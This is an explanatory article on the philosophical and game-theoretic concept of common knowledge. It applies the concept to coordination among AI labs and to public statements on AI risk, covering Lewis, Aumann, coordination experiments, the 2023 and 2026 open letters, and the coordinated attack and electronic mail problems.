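# Common knowledge and coordination on AI risk

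## What Lewis and Aumann meant by common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use the idea to explain how people manage to act together, such as how two people who lose each other in a department store both think of going to the coffee bar. Some people who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that private worry achieves little until it becomes public. On this view, the one-sentence statement on extinction risk published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, mattered more for what it let each reader assume about the others than for what it taught them about AI. Whether that is right depends partly on what common knowledge is. The philosopher David Lewis defined it in *Convention*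 (1969), and the game theorist Robert Aumann defined it differently in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976).

### A pause that neither lab wants to make alone

Suppose two frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models, must each decide whether to pause or continue work on a more powerful model. Neither sees the other's decision before making its own. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 4. A lab that pauses alone gets 0, because it loses its position and the other lab builds the model anyway. A lab that continues gets 3 whatever the other does. In the table, lab A's payoff comes first.

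| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A continues** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both labs like the joint pause best, but that alone does not give either of them a good reason to pause. Let *p* be the probability that A gives to B's pausing. Pausing is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and continuing is worth 3, so A does better by pausing only if *p* is more than 3/4. This is a coordination game, in which each party wants to do its part only if it expects the others to do theirs. Lewis took an example with the same structure from Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay together but only rabbits if they split up. If a lab instead got 5 by continuing while the other paused, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab would then do better by continuing, however confident it was that the other would pause.

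The 75% threshold depends on the payoffs, and the confidence A needs in each party rises with the number of parties. If a pause works only when four other labs all join, and their choices are independent, A needs to think each of them about 93% likely to pause. Lewis imagined a millionaire who offers to divide a fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends in $10, and who keeps the money if even one does not. He thought it practically certain that the millionaire would never have to pay.

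B faces the same table as A, so if B is rational, it will pause only if it is at least 75% confident that A will. For A to be that confident that B will pause, A must be at least 75% confident that B has that much confidence in A. B's confidence in A depends in turn on what B thinks A expects of B, and so on. Lewis called these higher-order expectations, and described how one person can work through them alone by replicating the other's reasoning, including the other's attempt to replicate theirs. He did not think people often do this at length. He thought that we rarely have expectations above about the fourth order, and that a situation that justifies a high-order expectation will normally justify the low-order ones directly.

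The obvious source of such expectations is agreement. When two people make an appointment, each gives the other evidence of where they intend to go, sees the other take in that evidence, and may see the other seeing this. Lewis added that they don't need to promise anything. Stating their present intentions is enough, since each then has an interest in doing what the other expects. This seems right for the payoffs in the table, because a lab that intends to continue gets 3 whatever the other lab does, so it gains nothing by pretending that it will pause.

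### What an announcement adds

People make an appointment openly, and that openness matters separately from the information they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student has heard privately that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, which means that everyone in the group knows the fact but not necessarily that the others know it. Each student may well think that nobody else has heard. If one of them then says it aloud to the class, the fact becomes common knowledge, even though nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

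An announcement of something everybody already knows can still change what people do, as an old puzzle about messy diners shows. Cathy, Jennifer and Mark have been eating spareribs. Cathy and Jennifer have barbecue sauce on their faces, but Mark does not. Each can see the other two faces but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on their face, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until everyone who is messy has wiped their face. All three already knew that at least one of them was messy, because each could see a messy face. Nobody moves at the first ring, but at the second, Cathy and Jennifer both wipe their faces.

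Cathy has reasoned that if her own face were clean, Jennifer would have seen two clean faces, concluded from the cook's words that the messy face was hers, and wiped it at the first ring. Jennifer did nothing, so Cathy's face must be messy. Jennifer has reasoned the same way about Cathy. The argument fails without the announcement, because Jennifer would have had no reason to suspect her own face even if she saw two clean ones, and Cathy could have inferred nothing from her inaction. Before the announcement, Cathy could not be sure that Jennifer knew someone was messy.

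With three messy diners, everyone already knows that everyone knows that someone is messy, but they lack the next level of mutual knowledge. In general, if *k* diners are messy, they have *k* − 1 levels of mutual knowledge before the cook speaks, and they all reach for their napkins at the *k*th ring. The solution requires the cook to tell the truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in a note, and the diners to trust one another's attention and reasoning. If Cathy suspected that Jennifer had not been listening, she would learn nothing from seeing no one reach for a napkin at the first ring.

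### Lewis's definition

The cook creates infinitely many levels of knowledge at a stroke, though nobody at the table has infinitely many thoughts. Lewis's definition explains how this is possible. In the wording that Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, examines, it has three clauses. A fact is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs *A* holds such that:

1. every member of the group has reason to believe that *A* holds;
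2. *A* indicates to every member that all the members have reason to believe that *A* holds;
3. *A* indicates the fact in question to every member.

Lewis called such a state of affairs a basis for common knowledge. In his sense of "indicates", *A* indicates something to Ann if, were she to have reason to believe that *A* held, she would *thereby* have reason to believe it. The "thereby" is important because, as Vromen observes, if we read the definition as an ordinary "if … then", *A* would indicate to Ann everything that she had reason to believe on any other ground, and the notion would be trivial.

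Suppose Ann and Bob run the two labs, and an independent evaluator sits down with them and reads out a test result showing that a new model is dangerous. The basis *A* is the evaluator reading the result to them both. Ann and Bob have reason to believe that this is happening because they can see and hear it. It indicates to each that the other has reason to believe it too, because they can see each other. It also indicates that the model is dangerous, if the evaluator is competent. If the evaluator had instead sent each of them a private letter, both would have had reason to believe the result, but neither would have had any indication that the other did.

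The higher levels then follow in steps. Ann has reason to believe the result, by the first and third clauses. By the second, the reading indicates to her that Bob has reason to believe that the reading took place. Lewis adds the premise that Ann has reason to believe that Bob shares her background information and her standards for drawing conclusions from evidence, at least nearly enough that the reading will indicate the same things to both of them. So the reading also indicates to Ann that Bob has reason to believe the result, and she therefore has reason to believe that he has reason to believe it. The same holds for Bob with regard to Ann. The reading also indicates this second-order conclusion to each of them, so repeating the step yields a third order, then a fourth, and so on.

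Lewis stated the crucial step without proving it. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, derived it from assumptions about the logic that each person endorses, and Vromen derives it from a weaker logic in which reasons are objects that combine to make further reasons. These repairs make the argument valid, but it still depends on the premise about shared standards, which cannot be taken for granted in the case of AI. If Ann suspects that Bob regards such tests as worthless, she has a reason to believe the result but no reason to believe that he has one, even if they both heard it plainly.

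Lewis's series consists of reasons to believe, which are not mental states, so nobody has to think infinitely many thoughts. He called it "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". Similarly, someone who can add has reason to accept every correct sum but will work out only a few of them. People come to believe what they have reason to believe if they are rational enough. Each further order of belief requires them to be more rational, and to have reason to think the others are more rational too, so normally only the first few orders will form.

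In a 1978 note, Lewis called his own term "unfortunate" because what is common knowledge in his sense may not be knowledge, and may not even be true. If the evaluator misread the result, Ann and Bob have "common knowledge" of a falsehood. "Common reason to believe" would have been a better name. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, see an advantage in Lewis's weaker conditions. People can have a reason to believe something without having completely ruled out that it is false, so they can meet Lewis's conditions even if they would fail a stricter test. Bozdag and Roy argue that Lewis's conditions capture what we ordinarily mean by calling something public.

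### Aumann's definition

Aumann's test is stricter than Lewis's, so strict that some philosophers doubt whether anyone ever passes it. It begins with a list of the possible states of the world. Each person has an information partition, which divides these states into cells so that the person cannot tell apart the states within a cell. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which somebody has sauce on their face. A person knows an event if it contains every state in the cell that includes the actual state.

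An event is common knowledge between two people if it contains every state reachable from the true state. One reaches a state by moving from the true state to any state that one person cannot distinguish from it, then to any state that the other person cannot distinguish from that one, and so on, alternating between the two people. Each move corresponds to one more "knows that" in the informal definition, which is why Aumann could show that the two definitions are equivalent. In his terminology, the reachable states form a cell of the "meet" of the two people's partitions, the finest partition that is coarser than both.

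The diners are an example. In the true state, Cathy and Jennifer are messy. Cathy cannot tell this state from one in which only Jennifer is messy, and in that second state Jennifer could not tell whether anyone was messy. Two moves therefore lead from the true state to one in which every face is clean. All three diners know that someone is messy, but this is not common knowledge until the cook announces it and so rules out the all-clean state for everyone.

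Knowledge in this model cannot be mistaken, because a person's cell always includes the true state, so the model cannot represent the evaluator's misreading. The model also assumes that each person knows the other's partition. Aumann held that this assumption does not make the model less general, because a full description of a state already includes who has received what information.

### The agreement theorem

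Aumann used his definition to prove that two people with the same prior "cannot agree to disagree". A person's prior is the probability they give to a claim before receiving their own information, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

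The proof is short. Let *P* be the set of states reachable from the true one. It consists of whole cells of person 1's partition, which do not overlap; call them *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on. It is common knowledge that person 1's posterior for the event *A* is *q*₁, so it must be *q*₁ in every one of these cells. For each cell *P*ⱼ, then,

p(*A* ∩ *P*ⱼ) / p(*P*ⱼ) = *q*₁, and hence p(*A* ∩ *P*ⱼ) = *q*₁ · p(*P*ⱼ).

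Summing over all the cells gives p(*A* ∩ *P*) = *q*₁ · p(*P*). *P* also consists of whole cells of person 2's partition, so the same argument gives p(*A* ∩ *P*) = *q*₂ · p(*P*). Since p(*P*) is not zero, *q*₁ = *q*₂.

Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" once one has the framework. The common prior lets the same p appear in both sums. Common knowledge makes each person's posterior constant over *P*, so the two sums cover the same set of states. Aumann showed that mutual knowledge would not be enough for this, using an example with four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. Person 1 can tell only whether the state is in {α, β} or {γ, δ}. Person 2 can tell only whether it is δ. The event *A* occurs in α and δ, and the true state is α.

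| State | Does *A* occur? | Person 1's posterior | Person 2's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| β | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| γ | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| δ | yes | 1/2 | 1 |

Person 1 knows that the state is α or β, and that person 2's posterior is 1/3 in both. Person 2 knows that person 1's posterior is 1/2, because it is 1/2 in every state. So each knows that the other's posterior differs from their own, and neither has made a mistake. The theorem does not apply, because person 2 does not know that person 1 knows person 2's posterior. Person 2 cannot rule out γ, and in γ person 1 could not rule out δ, where person 2's posterior would be 1.

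The two now state their probabilities in turn. Person 2 says "one third". Person 1 could already work this out, but the statement publicly rules out δ. Person 1 replies "one half", the same figure as before. This rules out γ, because if the state were γ, person 1 would now know it and would put the probability of *A* at 0. Person 2 is left with α and β and moves to 1/2, so the two now agree. If person 1 had said "one half" first, person 2 would have learned nothing from it. As in the diners example, person 2's statement told person 1 nothing new about the world, but it changed what person 2 could infer from the reply.

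*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that exchanges of this kind always end in agreement if the partitions are finite and the priors are the same. Agreement may take several rounds, because a probability alone does not show how much evidence it is based on. Somebody who starts with no view about a coin's bias will put the chance of heads at 2/3 after a single toss that comes up heads, and also after three heads and a tail. The exchange may also look unreasonable to an outsider. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case in which two perfectly rational people, speaking in turn, give the answer 1/4 four times between them and then both switch to 3/4. They show that almost any finite sequence of stated opinions could be the start of a rational dialogue, as long as nobody contradicts a speaker who has claimed certainty. A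 short transcript of two people agreeing or disagreeing is therefore poor evidence about whether they are reasoning well.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, a survey of the literature that followed Aumann, describe two scientists who both start by giving a proposition a probability of 75%. They run different experiments, arrive at 86% and 71%, and then exchange their figures until they agree on 78%. The proposition is false, so the experiments and discussion have moved them further from the truth. Since real experts keep disagreeing in public, at least one of the theorem's conditions must often fail.

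### Whether the two accounts are the same

Friedell analysed common knowledge shortly before Lewis, and well before Aumann. *On the structure of shared awareness* (Friedell, 1969) worked out an algebra for sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks …" and used it to define "common opinion". Friedell had circulated the analysis in a technical report two years earlier. Lewis and Aumann had more influence, and Cubitt and Sugden reject the common view that Lewis and Aumann define the same idea in different ways. In their view, Lewis offered a theory of how people reason from evidence to conclusions about one another, and the later definitions have no place for such reasoning.

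Lewis begins with an event that people witness and asks what it gives them reason to believe. Aumann begins with which states of the world each person can tell apart, and leaves open how they came to be able to do so. The difference affects how we would test whether a public statement about AI had made a fact common knowledge. Under Lewis's definition, we would ask whether those who saw the statement had reason to think that the others had seen it too and would draw the same conclusion from it. Under Aumann's, we would have to check every chain of the form "for all she knows, he thinks it possible that …", however long. If even one chain ended in a state where the fact was false, the fact would not be common knowledge.

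## The case that public statements make coordination possible

The cook in the sparerib puzzle told the diners something they all knew, and it changed what they did. Supporters of public statements on AI risk expect a similar effect among people who are worried about AI. At its strongest, their argument runs as follows:

1. Many people who build or study advanced AI privately take the risk of catastrophe seriously.
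2. Each of them thinks that few colleagues agree, or expects to pay a price for speaking up.
3. A joint statement that everyone can see, and can see others seeing, removes both obstacles for the whole group at once.
4. Action that makes sense only if enough others join in, such as a pause, then becomes reasonable.

Experiments and market data from outside AI give some support to the claims about how public events affect action. There is much less evidence that AI researchers hide their worries or misjudge their colleagues.

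### Private worry

A widespread worry might stay hidden for two reasons. One is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. The other is preference falsification, in which people misstate their views in public because of social or career pressure. Each can make the other worse. If worried researchers keep quiet, their colleagues may take the silence for indifference, and speaking up then looks riskier than it is.

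Michael, Holtzman and colleagues looked for this kind of misjudgement in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). In May and June 2022 they asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on language models, whether they agreed with each of about 30 statements and what share of the field would agree. Some 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed objected only that nuclear war set the bar too high. So serious worry was already common months before ChatGPT came out.

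The researchers misjudged one another's views on several subjects. They guessed that 47% of the field believed scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. About two thirds thought that most work in the field was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than respondents predicted, and Michael and colleagues suggest that these critics may be less likely to speak in public. But respondents correctly predicted that the field would split almost evenly on whether researchers should prioritize artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

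The average guess can be accurate even when individual guesses are wrong. On whether governments should regulate NLP systems, 41% of respondents said yes and the average guess was about right, but 31% guessed that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would say yes. Anyone in that group who favoured regulation had at least about twice as many allies as they thought. The survey doesn't support the argument much further than this, because its 327 respondents made up about 5% of the field's active authors and came disproportionately from the United States and from Twitter, and nobody asked them whether they concealed their views.

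The evidence that people in AI concealed their concerns about its risks is mostly testimony. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that even people in AI believed there were only a handful of "doomers", but that many expressed such concerns privately. Hendrycks was well placed to hear these conversations, but he was also promoting the Center's statement at the time.

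People may also fail to act on a danger they can plainly see. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) draws on a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student in a group could see the smoke, but also two people who seemed unconcerned.

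Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* reproduces a passage in which Yudkowsky observes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. People leave the building when the alarm rings because they know that everyone else has heard it and that nobody will laugh at them. Yudkowsky thought that no event would give people the same assurance about AGI. Grace (2021) restated this as a claim about common knowledge and disputed it, partly because people often ignore real fire alarms. Grace thinks that evidence usually accumulates, discussion grows, and a few brave people accept the embarrassment of speaking early. A joint statement would at least ease that embarrassment, since nobody has to speak alone.

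### How an audience learns about itself

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe asked why societies spend so much on ceremonies, rallies and other public events whose content the audience already knows. He argues that these events let each person see what the others know. In one of his examples, two colleagues separated on a crowded bus both hear a friend on the pavement invite them for a drink, but each may stay on board because neither can tell whether the other heard. Chwe thinks some ritual buildings and council chambers seat people in an inward-facing circle so that everyone can see that everyone else is paying attention.

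People with plenty of like-minded friends can still fail to coordinate through private conversation. Chwe shows why with a small network, which we can imagine as four researchers, Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan. Each is willing to sign a public demand if at least three of the four sign, and each knows only what their own friends are willing to do. Suppose the friendships form a ring, so that Ann and Carol are both friends with Bob and Dan, but not with each other. Ann knows that three people are willing, including herself, but she does not know about Carol. If Carol were unwilling, Bob would know of only one willing person besides himself, and he would not sign. Ann therefore cannot count on Bob or, for the same reason, on Dan. The others are in the same position, so nobody signs.

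Now suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol are all friends and that Dan is friends only with Carol. There are still four friendships, but Ann, Bob and Carol each know that all three are willing, and each knows that the other two know it, so all three can sign. Chwe uses this to explain why close-knit groups often mobilise better than loose networks, even though news travels faster through loose ones. For people scattered across competing labs, whose friendships may look more like the ring, a public list of names provides the common knowledge that the missing friendships would have provided.

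Chwe's quantitative evidence comes from television advertising. People have more reason to buy some products if others buy them too. For example, a job-listings website is useless to job seekers unless employers also use it. One such site, Monster.com, bought slots in 1999 during both the Super Bowl and a much-anticipated interview with Monica Lewinsky. If a popular programme creates common knowledge, because its viewers know how many others are watching, sellers of these "social" goods should pay extra to advertise on it.

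Chwe tested this on 119 brands that advertised on the three main American networks in three months of 1988 and 1989. The 18 social brands paid an average of $10.20 for every thousand households they reached, against $5.40 for the other 101. They also bought slots on more popular programmes, with average audiences of 7.1 million households against 5.6 million. Most of the price difference reflected who was watching. After Chwe controlled for viewers' age, sex, income and other characteristics, the premium fell to $1.17, or about 20%.

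That is a respectable result for a theory about something as hard to measure as what viewers think of other viewers. But 13 of the 18 social brands were beers, and Chwe concedes that the result may reflect something particular to beer drinkers. The prices also reflect only what advertisers were willing to pay for, and advertisers can be wrong about what persuades their customers.

### From common knowledge to action

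Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested the effect on behaviour directly in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*. They ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. The experiments paired people online as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small but certain profit, or try to make hot dogs and buns with the other for a larger one. Working together paid off only if both chose it.

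The experimenters varied what players knew about the chance to earn more. Under private knowledge, a player learned of it but did not know what the partner knew. Under shared knowledge, the player also learned that the partner knew of it or, in a further version, that the partner knew that the player knew. Under common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced it to both. According to Thomas in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15% of players tried to cooperate under private knowledge, about 50% under shared knowledge and about 85% under common knowledge. The rate under private knowledge stayed low when the experimenters changed the payoffs or the number of players.

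If one of the two labs considering a pause expected its rival to cooperate as often as the players who heard the loudspeaker, it would value pausing at 4 × 0.85 = 3.4, which is more than the 3 it gets by continuing. With only shared knowledge, pausing would be worth 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the lab would continue. The comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the experimenters chose payoffs under which no player could gain by defecting on a partner who cooperated. They also controlled the loudspeaker, so the players had no reason to doubt its announcements.

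The experiment doesn't show what people were thinking. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) point out in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without thinking about one another. A public signal might prompt people to coordinate just as directly, so the researchers asked people what the characters in short stories believed. In one story, two neighbours, Edward and Sally, see a car crash in front of them both. Participants were on average 88% confident that the characters knew of the crash. Their confidence was 76% for beliefs about beliefs two levels deep and still 73% at six levels, which is far more than anyone can comfortably follow. People seem to treat an openly witnessed event as grounds for any number of such beliefs, much as Lewis's theory would suggest.

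Participants also made mistakes. In another version, Sally hears about the crash from a roommate and Edward has no idea that she knows. Participants judged endlessly nested beliefs to be justified 23% of the time, compared with 63% for the public crash. Someone who makes this mistake about AI would assume that a worry is common knowledge because they and their friends all share it.

Pinker, a cognitive psychologist who worked on both studies, brought this research together for general readers in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows …* (2025), which extends the idea to money, bank runs, friendship, blushing and political protest. According to *The problem with common knowledge*, a press article on the book, he thinks repressive regimes worry less about what individuals privately know than about that knowledge becoming common. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why is your head not exploding?*,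 Pinker says that a protest can bring down a government by creating common knowledge, while punishing people for their opinions leads them to falsify their preferences and sets off "spirals of silence". The argument about AI combines the same two ideas, that people stay silent and that a public event can end the silence.

Some supporters also hope that common knowledge could partly replace regulation. Most drivers would stop at a red light even if there were no fines, because they expect the cross traffic to have a green one. Similarly, if the heads of the leading labs all believed that an uncontrollable AI would destroy everyone, including whoever built it, and knew that the others believed it too, none would have a reason to race. On this view, the belief that AGI is inevitable is dangerous in itself. This view is right if the labs are in a coordination game.

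### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to open up discussion, since "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously. In other words, the organisers wanted to overcome both preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance.

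The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities also signed. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact and published many prominent names together, so none of those signatories had to go first. This work takes time and favours. In *The Costly Coordination Mechanism of Common Knowledge*, an influential post on the forum LessWrong, Pace (2018) had already urged readers to think of common knowledge as something a group has to spend resources to create.

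It became common knowledge, at least among people who follow AI closely, that these particular people had signed this sentence. An engineer at OpenAI could now raise extinction risk at work knowing that the chief executive had signed, and that colleagues knew it too. The three chief executives each had reason to believe that the other two had seen their signatures. This was a real change if people had previously kept quiet for fear of seeming eccentric. But the sentence is short enough for people with very different plans to sign, and it does not indicate what any of them would do if the others held back.

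The effect among the wider public is harder to judge. Pinker notes that social media posts are not literally common knowledge, because each user gets a personalised feed, although counts of likes and reposts make them feel like it. The same caution applies to a web page that people mostly hear about through such feeds, since a reader can see who signed the statement but has to guess who else has read it.

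### Pacing the Frontier

Three years later, employees of the frontier labs published a statement with a more specific request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. It says every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace the automated development of AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, and Nolan adds that they want the option of one later.

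One of the signatories, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason consistent with Lewis's account: "this statement helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Schulman, who had also signed the 2023 sentence, wanted the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. This use of the argument is modest because it requires the labs to know that their rivals' staff want a way to coordinate, but doesn't yet require anyone to trust a rival to stop.

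The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on 28 July, the day it was published. It then had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. This was new information for Meta employees, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 list.

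On the first day, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, with only their employer listed. An anonymous signature can still reduce pluralistic ignorance, because a worried employee who trusts the organisers' checks can see that others at the same company agree. It does much less to reduce preference falsification, because the signatory has still not spoken under their own name. Colleagues cannot tell whether the signatory is a new recruit or their own manager, or whom to approach about acting together. If a pause depended on a few key people, anonymous signatures would not show whether those people supported it.

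The anonymous signatures also suggest, more clearly than anything in the 2022 survey, that AI workers see a risk in speaking openly. More than 260 people endorsed a mild request to their government, one that several of their bosses had signed, but withheld their names. Some may simply value their privacy. The signatures do not show how many others declined to sign at all, or whether they did so out of fear or disagreement.

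### Shared scientific assessments

Statements of concern show who is worried, but governments that want to coordinate also need a shared account of the risks, which international scientific assessments can supply. Dozens of governments nominated expert advisers for the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and whose second edition came out in February 2026. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to report every year to a meeting of governments.

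Such a report resembles the student telling the class that the instructor will be late. Officials in Washington, Beijing and Brussels may each have read the same studies, but they can't be sure what the others have read. When their governments have helped choose the experts and attend the panel's presentation of its findings, each knows that the others have received the text, and each can refer to a passage without first establishing that it exists. Governments can also discuss an assessment more easily than a petition, since nobody has to say that they are afraid. Whether the others believe the text depends on Lewis's premise about shared standards of evidence.

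## Whether common knowledge can be reached, and whether coordination needs it

When governments receive a scientific report together, none can be certain that the others will read it. Even a small doubt of this kind rules out common knowledge under the strict definition. If Ann thinks there is a slight chance that Bob missed an announcement, she does not know that he knows what it said, and common knowledge requires her to know that. Computer scientists and philosophers have used such doubts to argue that people and machines seldom or never have common knowledge. If they are right, either coordination is harder than it looks or it does not need common knowledge.

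### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army camp on hills overlooking an enemy in the valley. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose, so neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. The generals have no plan, and their only messenger takes an hour to cross the valley, where the enemy may capture him. Gray introduced this "coordinated attack" problem in 1978, and Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, worked out what it implies for networks of computers.

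Suppose General A proposes an attack at dawn and the messenger reaches General B. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows it. B realises that A will not attack without confirmation, so B sends an acknowledgement, which also gets through. A now knows that B knows the plan, but B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to confirm receiving it. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but the next level always requires another message.

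A more elaborate exchange of messages would not help. Suppose some protocol guaranteed a joint attack after *k* + 1 deliveries. Whoever sends the last message must attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the protocol never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and *k* deliveries would have been enough. Repeating the argument removes every message, until the generals attack without having communicated at all, which is impossible because they began with no plan to attack. The only way to guarantee that neither general attacks alone is for neither to attack.

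Halpern (2002) explains in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* that the generals can be sure of attacking together only if the attack is common knowledge between them. They fail because, with an unreliable messenger, it can never become common knowledge that a message has arrived. Halpern and Moses proved more generally that when messages may fail to arrive, the only facts that become common knowledge are those that would have become so if no message had arrived. Two people with a shared clock can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but they cannot create any by sending each other messages that may not arrive.

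Even a message that is sure to arrive does not create common knowledge if its timing is uncertain. A fact becomes common knowledge only if everyone's information changes at the same moment, and Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) note in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that "timing frictions" rule this out in many realistic settings. If people read a signed statement over days or weeks, with no date by which everybody is sure to have read it, it never becomes common knowledge in this sense.

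Real generals would presumably attack without common knowledge. In the doctoral thesis *Uncommon Knowledge*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman imagines them explaining to their king that they did not feel ready because they had exchanged only 17 messages. The generals' trouble comes from insisting on a guarantee. In the LessWrong post *Contra Common Knowledge* (Demski, 2023), the AI researcher Abram Demski gives them payoffs. A joint attack is worth 1 to each general, a lone attack is worth −2 and no attack is worth 0. The messenger fails 1% of the time. If A writes "I will attack at noon" and then does so, B does best to attack on reading the message. A can therefore expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97, much better than the 0 from not attacking, even though the generals have no common knowledge of anything relevant.

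### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein had already devised a harder case in 1989, in which even players who weigh the odds fail to coordinate. It applies directly to the two labs considering a pause. Suppose a danger exists with probability 1/2, and only lab A can test for it. If there is no danger, a lab that pauses gets 0 and a lab that continues gets 3, whatever the other does. If there is a danger, the earlier payoffs apply (4 each for a joint pause, 0 for pausing alone, 3 for continuing), so pausing is the better choice only if the other lab is more than 75% likely to pause.

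When A finds the danger, its computer automatically notifies B's. The computers then automatically confirm every message they receive, including confirmations. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each lab sees how many messages it has received and then decides.

If B has heard nothing, there is a 99% chance that no danger exists, so B continues. Now take the case where A has found the danger but received no confirmation. Either its message went missing, which had a probability of 0.01, or the message arrived and B's confirmation went missing, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that A's own message went missing is therefore

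0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0099) ≈ 50.25%.

In that case B has heard nothing and will continue. Even if B were certain to pause in the other case, pausing would be worth at most 4 × 0.4975 = 1.99 to A, so A continues too.

Next suppose that B has received A's message but no reply to its confirmation. By the same arithmetic, B assigns a 50.25% probability to its confirmation having been lost. In that case A would be in the position just described and would continue, so B continues too. The same argument applies to A after it receives one confirmation, to B after it receives two messages, and so on indefinitely. Neither lab pauses even after a hundred confirmations, when they have many levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge of the danger.

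This result depends on the payoffs. A lab whose last message went unanswered can be at most 49.75% confident that the other will pause, below the required 75%. If continuing were worth 1 instead of 3, the required confidence would be only 25% and the argument would fail at its second step. Lederman's thesis points out that people usually lose less from a failed attempt to coordinate than they would gain from a successful one. If a friend misses a meeting, for example, you wait fifteen minutes and go home. A lab that fears it would permanently lose its position by pausing alone may be an exception.

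The automatic confirmations matter just as much. Suppose A sends a single message and both labs know that no reply will follow. If B plans to pause on receiving it, A can be 99% sure that B will pause, so pausing is worth 3.96 to A. When B receives the message, it knows that A has found the danger and expects A to pause. Both can now reasonably pause, although they know far less about each other than they did after a hundred confirmations. Rubinstein's own paper noted that limiting the number of messages makes coordination possible. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), whose work the thesis describes, made messages voluntary and added a small penalty for attention. They found that coordinating after a few messages is then stable in the long run, unlike ignoring every message.

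According to the thesis, people who play the electronic mail game in experiments coordinate more often than the theory predicts, but less often than people who receive information openly. Lederman's explanation is that players carry over habits from ordinary conversation, where a message and a reply are normally enough, but that the odd set-up makes some of them hesitate.

### What a broadcast does

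Also in 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker standard than common knowledge, which allows no doubt at any level. A group has common *p*-belief in a fact if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on. Common 90% belief, for example, allows up to 10% doubt at each level.

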